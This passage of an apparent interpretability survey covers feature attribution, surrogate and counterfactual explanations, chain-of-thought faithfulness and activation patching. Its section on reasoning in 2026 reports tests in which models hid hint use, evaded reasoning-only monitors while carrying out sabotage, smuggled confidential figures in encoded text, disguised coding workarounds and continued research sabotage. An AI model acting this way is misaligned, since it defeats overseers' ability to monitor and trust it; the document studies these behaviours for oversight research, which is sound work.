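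The objections show that the test can't rank methods, and that a map may fail on one task and pass on another. But they don't justify relying on a map that stays the same when the whole network is random, since no learned lower layers remain to explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a debugging tool has to depend on the model. Researchers have since found that several methods for explaining a network's internals can also produce plausible results on random networks.

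### Manipulation and disagreement

LIME and SHAP explain a model using its outputs on altered inputs, which may look nothing like real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender but had harmless-looking explanations. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME no longer ranked race as the most important feature for any test case, and SHAP no longer did so for 84 percent of them. Using both methods gives some protection, because classifiers built to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a dedicated defence. Gradient methods have a related weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers altered images so that the saliency map changed arbitrarily while the output stayed the same.

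The methods also often disagree about models that weren't built to fool them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put less than a tenth of their eleven highest-ranked words in the same position. In a separate survey, 86 percent of answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

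Some of this disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. On COMPAS, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with another method that multiplies by the input. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, while the second divides a total among the parts of the input, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The units being scored may matter too. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored super-pixels and their rankings correlated at 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and correlated at 0.001. The methods differ as well as the units, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping pixels.

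*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that scoring methods agree about them. Users then don't have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what happens when an input changes. A better method can't remove every conflict either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on income and another, equally accurate, more on savings. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable.

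### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the AND and OR example is general. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

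Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or stays flat when one input increases a little, and decides by looking at that input's score. Call the chance of correctly recognising a rise the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly recognising a flat output the specificity, both for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so no rule based on the score is guaranteed to beat a coin.

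The three-neuron network and the formula $y = x$ both give 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at $x = 1$. By completeness, the input must score 1 in both cases, even though raising $x$ to 1.1 increases the formula's output and not the network's. With several inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near $x$ and any chosen score by adjusting what the model does between $x$ and the baseline.

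The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously near $x$, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise-linear functions that behave in the chosen way near $x$, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, for example. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes.

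Scoring methods may work better on trained networks than a worst-case theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one input by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and compared the effect with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

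One can still defend SHAP by saying that it was designed to divide up a total and does so correctly, but people use it for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome. The exclusive OR shows that a value near zero doesn't imply this.

They recommend stating the question and then querying the model directly. Their example uses ten inputs, such as the pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in those inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. The test gives no false positives and detects over 90 percent of real effects. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could do this for a whole image.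 Counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that alters the prediction, also start from a direct question.

### Prompts and retrieved passages

Most current work on input attribution concerns language models. A typical user has a model that answers questions from retrieved documents, and wants to know which passages an answer came from. The obvious method, called leave-one-out, is to delete one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is not an obstacle here, because the score directly measures the effect of deletion, which is what the user wants to know.

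The main difficulty is compute, because a hundred passages need a hundred extra runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a guarantee that depends on the model being stable. Other methods follow LIME and fit a sparse surrogate to runs with random passages removed. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) treats the choice of which passages to include in the next run as a search problem. It scores sentences because single tokens give too many combinations to search, and a score for a whole paragraph may not show which part mattered.

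Leave-one-out misses redundancy, just as ablating one neuron at a time does. Suppose two passages both state the answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting one passage changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which *TokenShapley* (2025) computes for the tokens of a context, split the credit between them. The two passages together add 2.2 to the log-probability, so each gets 1.1. But two passages that are useless alone and sufficient together would also get 1.1 each. These are the OR and AND cases again, and telling them apart requires a separate score for the pair. The number of pairs and larger groups grows rapidly with the number of passages. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, whose work *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* cites, have proved that these group scores can be recovered if only a few of them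 matter and they are scattered at random.

The model may also have learned the answer in training, which would be a third source. It would then give the answer a high probability with no passages at all, so every passage would score close to zero, including one that states the answer word for word. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this case. Deletion scores correctly measure the effect on probability here, but a reader who wants a citation needs to know which passage supports the answer, whether or not the model needed it.

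Long answers are harder to explain because the tokens a model generates influence later ones. If a model adds up three prices, writes down the total and then works out the tax, the tax depends directly on the total. A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence on each new token will miss most of the prices' influence on the tax. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph that includes the influence of generated tokens on later ones, and follows every path back to the prompt. The nodes are tokens of text, so this is still an explanation of inputs and outputs, even though it shows the steps between them.

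Researchers now judge these methods mostly by deletion tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two of them on models of up to 32 billion weights. The disruption test blanks out the highest-scoring tokens, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. The recovery test blanks out all the other tokens, which should not lower that probability. Both tests are necessary because an input can pass one and fail the other. If the prediction depends on two inputs together (AND), blanking out either one lowers the probability, so the top-scoring input passes the disruption test but fails the recovery test. If either input is enough on its own (OR), the results are reversed.

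Passing the tests can still be misleading. *DMDIntel* (2026) proposes a new attribution method and reports that masking the tokens it ranks highest consistently caused the largest or second-largest drop in accuracy and confidence among the methods compared. Integrated gradients also did well on a hate speech dataset by picking out a few explicit slurs, but overlooked words that mattered only in context. Some versions of the test use each token's score as its chance of being kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. It therefore controls how much information each method retains.

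Blanking out tokens can also create unnatural inputs, a long-standing concern. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining faithfulness with two conditions: the scores must predict the effects of masking, and the model must have seen masked text in training. An ordinary language model fails the second condition if the test replaces tokens with zeros. Deleting a whole passage is safer because the remaining text is usually still ordinary.

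## Describing a whole model from its behaviour

Deleting a passage and seeing an answer change explains only that answer. A lender may want to know how its model treats applicants in general. Surveys such as *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) call explanations of single predictions local and explanations of a model's overall behaviour global. A global explanation also covers inputs that nobody has tried yet, so the natural way to test it is to use it to predict what the model will do with them.

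### Global surrogates

LIME fits a simple formula near one input. A global surrogate imitates the network everywhere. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. Their program builds the tree by querying the network:

1. Record the network's answer to every training input, ignoring the correct answers.
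2. Find the question that best separates inputs to which the network gives different answers, and split the data on it.
3. Repeat on each branch. If few real inputs reach a branch, make up new ones that resemble the data and query the network on those.
4. Stop when the network gives nearly the same answer throughout each branch, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

The surrogate's fidelity is the share of held-out inputs on which it agrees with the network, whereas its accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. If a network choosing between two answers is right 90 percent of the time, and a surrogate tree agrees with it 90 percent of the time, the tree's accuracy could be anything from 80 to 100 percent.

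A surrogate can have high fidelity and still explain very little. If a network rejects 5 percent of loan applicants, the surrogate "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95 percent but explains none of the rejections. Researchers should therefore report fidelity separately for approvals and rejections, and compare it with the fidelity of always giving the network's most common answer.

Some networks are too complicated for a small tree to imitate well. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree on a network's output probabilities for images of handwritten digits. The network was right on 99.21 percent of test images and the tree on 96.76 percent, so they must have disagreed on at least 2.45 percent. A tree trained directly on the correct labels reached only 94.45 percent. But each question in the first tree used a weighted sum of all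 the pixels, which is much harder to read than "is income below 30,000?"

Fidelity also depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose a network rejects everyone with a low income, and in one city 95 percent of applicants live in a postcode that matches their income group. A surrogate that uses only the postcode has a fidelity of 95 percent there. In a city where postcode and income are unrelated, and half of the applicants have low incomes, its fidelity is 50 percent. Testing on held-out data from the first city would never reveal this, so a surrogate also needs testing on data unlike those used to build it, preferably data in which the previously correlated inputs are uncorrelated.

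Someone can exploit the same correlations on purpose. For *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail model that used race and gender, then produced high-fidelity surrogates that mentioned neither. Participants with a legal background were much more willing to trust the model after reading the misleading surrogates.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that people should stop using surrogates for important decisions. Rudin reasons that if a surrogate matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network, and if it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. A defendant can't tell whether their case is one of those. Rudin concludes that developers should instead train a model that people can read.

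Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of data in which each column means something. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which can use more than 130 inputs. A list of three rules predicts arrests within two years about as accurately. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

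COMPAS also shows how a surrogate can mislead. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple formula to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the formula got the effect of age wrong, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. If COMPAS were a published list of rules, people could check this directly.

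One reply is that the people who need an explanation often can't replace the model. ProPublica had no say over which score the courts used, and a surrogate was one of the few ways it could investigate the score.

Simple kinds of model aren't always readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a small network. Even when people can follow a model, this doesn't always help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people were better at predicting the outputs of a transparent model with few inputs, but worse at noticing its large mistakes when they could see how it worked, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

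The dilemma also depends on the assumption that an explanation has to reproduce every output. A statement such as "The model never approves anyone with an income below 20,000" could be exactly true and might be all a regulator needs, even though it leaves most of the model unexplained.

Rudin's argument is strong for loans and bail, where a few columns of data contain most of the useful information. It is much weaker for language models, because nobody has a list of rules that can do the same tasks. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. But *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a network can treat two patches as similar when people see no resemblance, so its comparisons need explaining too.

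### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about the lender's general policy than about what would have led to an approval. A counterfactual explanation answers this by giving the smallest change to the input that flips the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

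$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance from the real input $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ until the model's output is close enough to $y'$.

AND and OR have the same Shapley values at the input (1, 1), but their counterfactuals differ. Changing either input flips the output of AND, whereas both must change to flip the output of OR.

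The weakness is the distance measure, because somebody has to decide how to compare changes in different units. For example, a model might approve applicants if their income in thousands, minus 15 for each past default, is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one default scores 15, and would be approved if they either had no default or earned 15,000 more. If one default counts as much as 10,000 of income, the smallest change is to remove the default. If it counts as much as 20,000, the smallest change is to earn more. Both explanations are true, but only the one about income is useful to the applicant, who can't undo a default. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) therefore restricts the search to changes that a person could make.

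The smallest change to an image that flips the model's output is often a faint pattern of noise that people can't see. This is a fact about the model, but a radiologist would learn nothing from it. Researchers can limit the search to realistic images by using a second model to generate them, but the explanation then also depends on which images the second model can produce.

A dishonest developer can manipulate counterfactual explanations, just as they can manipulate surrogates. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seemed to require equally large changes from different groups. After a slight alteration to one group's inputs, however, the models accepted much smaller changes from that group. The search for a counterfactual starts from one point and stops at the nearest solution it finds, so it can miss an easier one elsewhere.

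### Written hypotheses and simulatability

A behavioural explanation can also be a sentence, such as "the model recommends cheaper products to people who mention being students". It can refer to things that no single column or word represents, but a reader, not a formula, has to turn it into a prediction.

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. In a counterfactual test, the reader sees an input, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. A fair test also measures how well readers predict without the explanation. If they are right 80 percent of the time without it and 85 percent with it, the explanation removes a quarter of their errors.

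Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests on people, using five types of explanation for text and tabular data. Most types made no clear difference. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that compares an input with similar examples helped with changed inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

Language models can write hypotheses about their own behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these explanations help a reader predict the model's other answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation's precision is the share of such predictions that match the model's actual answers. Its generality is the variety of questions it applies to, which matters because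 an explanation that covers only eagles would be precise but nearly useless. The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and the more plausible ones were not more precise.

A model's answers about itself can still contain information that other observers lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, managed 31.8 percent. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. A model's self-description is therefore a useful hypothesis, but it needs the same testing as a hypothesis from any other source.

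### Planting hints

Since late 2024, many language models have written out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This text consists of output tokens, so it is behaviour. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and researchers have to check whether it matches what produced the answer. The text may also help cause the answer, since generated tokens influence later ones.

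One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, so on those other tasks the answer did not depend on most of the reasoning.

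The most common test checks whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a known cause of its answer. Researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint planted in the prompt, and select the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted hints for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and only one of 426 explanations for the resulting wrong answers mentioned the hint.

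Models trained to reason at length more often mention the hints that influenced them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek R1 did so 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without that training. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), R1 did so only 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. The two studies used different hints, and the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

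Some answers change between two runs by chance, and a careful test has to subtract these. Suppose a question has four options, and the hint points to one that the model did not choose the first time. If 20 percent of answers switch to the hinted option and 8 percent switch to the other two unchosen options combined, then about 4 percent would probably have switched to the hinted option by chance, and the hint caused only about 16 of the 20 percentage points.

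Anthropic also tried to raise the rates by training Claude on harder tasks where reasoning was more useful. The rates rose at first, then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, it rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

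These results count against reading a chain of thought as a complete explanation, but they count less against using it to catch a model planning something difficult. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning, so it is not surprising to find it not mentioning the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, planted clues that took real work to use. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models which used these clues almost always worked through them in the visible text.

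### Less informative reasoning in 2026

METR's result is reassuring only as long as difficult work requires written reasoning, and the newest models need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The same is presumably true of Claude Fable 5.2, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on the widely available Fable.

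OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed measurements. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning before it answered, the model could do many more tasks than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task a model can complete without reasoning first may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. In some tests, the monitor has to judge whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer. In others, it has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of runs without misbehaviour it clears, so a monitor has to do both to score well. A monitor that catches 80 percent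 and clears 90 percent gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0.

A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tests once the chains were long.

The gap did not close on every task. In one set of health questions, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Oddly, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

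A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, sometimes because Astra was worse at hiding what it was doing. When the models had to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol hid them more cleverly. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions did worse on Astra overall.

The system card also reports how well each model could control its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug and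 then answered correctly, so its written reasoning did not show how it found the answer.

This ability matters most if a model uses it to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the reasoning, but it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, though that set is growing.

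OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and it doesn't attribute the rise to a change in architecture. Controllability rose as performance on tasks without reasoning improved.

As models write less, counts of what appears in their reasoning also become harder to compare, because these counts include only what a model writes down. In simulated coding work, for example, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol.

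Chains of thought can still reveal things that someone reading only the outputs might miss. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. A later version of the model continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did so, its outputs were much more likely to differ from its reasoning than those of other Claude models.

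OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI is investigating monitoring of the model's activations as one alternative.

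## Finding which activations cause a behaviour

A linear probe predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from a weighted sum of activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Probes and causes

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

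A probe can miss information that affects a model's output or find information that doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at an object's position affected the count, although a probe could hardly read the count there. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the same positions, but changing the activations had no effect. By then, attention had apparently stopped carrying information from those positions to the one that produces the answer.

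Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear probe, can give a large weight to a direction that the network ignores. In a finite sample, even such a direction has a slight chance covariance with the target. If directions are uncorrelated, least squares sets each weight to the covariance divided by the variance. A direction the network uses, with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, then gets a weight of 0.5, while an ignored direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted this way predict the target well but fail when researchers use them to intervene. Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because the probes failed on a toy transformer even with exhaustive data. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, mostly solved the problem when the researchers chose the size of the penalty by testing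 interventions.

A probe can still be a good starting point for a causal experiment. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and found that a probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one tile, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) achieved the same effect just by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream.

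Often only part of the information a probe uses causes the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into learned features and ablated some of them. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

### Activation patching

Activation patching looks for causes without a probe. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the usual procedure:

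1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" (Rome) and "The Louvre is in" (Paris). Call the first one clean and the second one corrupted.
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at one token, with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".
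5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

Researchers usually normalise the result:

$$\text{effect restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the patch restored (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour. Scores can be negative or above 1, and those of different components don't have to add up to 1.

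The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing it with its Italian translation shows where the model handles the language. Patching can't show how the model handles anything the two prompts have in common. For example, with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can't find the components that make the model answer with a country, because both prompts need them.

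### Choices that change the result

**Denoising and noising.** The procedure above, called denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether an activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't restore the behaviour while "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already includes the earlier parts' contributions.

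Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later layers may rely on an activation's average as a sort of constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies between prompts. Resampled ablation uses the activation's value from another prompt, which is the noising just described. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampled ablation because the researcher controls what changes and the activations stay closer to ones the model normally produces.

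Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. If patching component A changes the output, A may act only through component B, or it may act directly while B strengthens the signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes only what one chosen component receives from A. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

Logit differences are a popular metric because components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up. Probabilities don't add up this way. With two possible answers, adding 2 to a logit difference of 0 raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, but adding 2 to a difference of 5 raises it only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. Accuracy is even less useful for exploration, because a component can matter without changing the top answer on its own.

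Logit differences can also mislead. In the example with 3 and −1, a patch that only damaged the model until the two logits were equal would move the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25. Checking the two logits separately would expose this.

Even with good choices, patching one component at a time misses interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how many it misses if the effect is a cubic formula. With two components, the formula has ten terms, and three of them ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) involve both. Where the connection is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, patching each component separately cannot detect these three terms, which are 30 percent of the total. With five components, it misses 71.4 percent of the terms.

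### The indirect-object circuit

The classic application is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the restaurant, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, and one can find it by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and giving the one that remains. On 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

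GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues made corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They then used path patching, working backwards from the output, to find which heads cause the behaviour.

They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, accounted for much of the preference for "Mary". These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, they passed names through the heads' weight matrices. The same name was among the top five logits over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

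The researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries to find what directs them to "Mary" and not "John". They identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching these paths made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have recorded at each position which token came before. Both kinds mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Patching in outputs from sentences where this position differed lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. With different names in the same positions, the drop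 was less than 8 percent as large as that from patching the S-inhibition heads.

Finally, Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over, an example of self-repair. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads in seven classes: 3 name movers, 2 negative name movers, 8 backup name movers, 4 S-inhibition heads, and a combined 9 duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

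They tested the circuit in three ways, using mean ablation to switch heads off:

- **Faithfulness.** With every head outside the circuit switched off, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance.
- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything the model uses, switching off the same heads in both should leave them with similar scores. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.
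- **Minimality.** For every head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the original value.

The completeness result is the most worrying, because it means the model can do the task in ways the circuit doesn't include. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one.

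The explanation does make a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model uses the repeated name to find the answer, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

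The circuit covers only attention heads. Switching off any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but switching them all off left the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

### Searching larger models

Patching needs a separate run for every component and pair of prompts. This is manageable for 144 heads, but *AtP* (2024) notes that a large model may have billions of nodes. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effects from gradients. If $a$ is an activation, $a'$ its value on the other prompt, and $M$ the metric, then

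$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once.

The estimate uses a linear approximation of the metric, which is often inaccurate. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, so the first gets 99.995 percent. If patching lowers the first score to −2, that token's share falls to 12 percent. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.05 percentage points, because the softmax is almost flat there.

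The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components this way and compared the scores with real patching. The $R^2$ was only 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation for one robot-control model ($r$ = 0.089).

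Reducing the errors may take little extra computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in a test on GPT-2, so it makes sense to patch those exactly and estimate the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a term for the curvature, which requires one extra gradient-like calculation.

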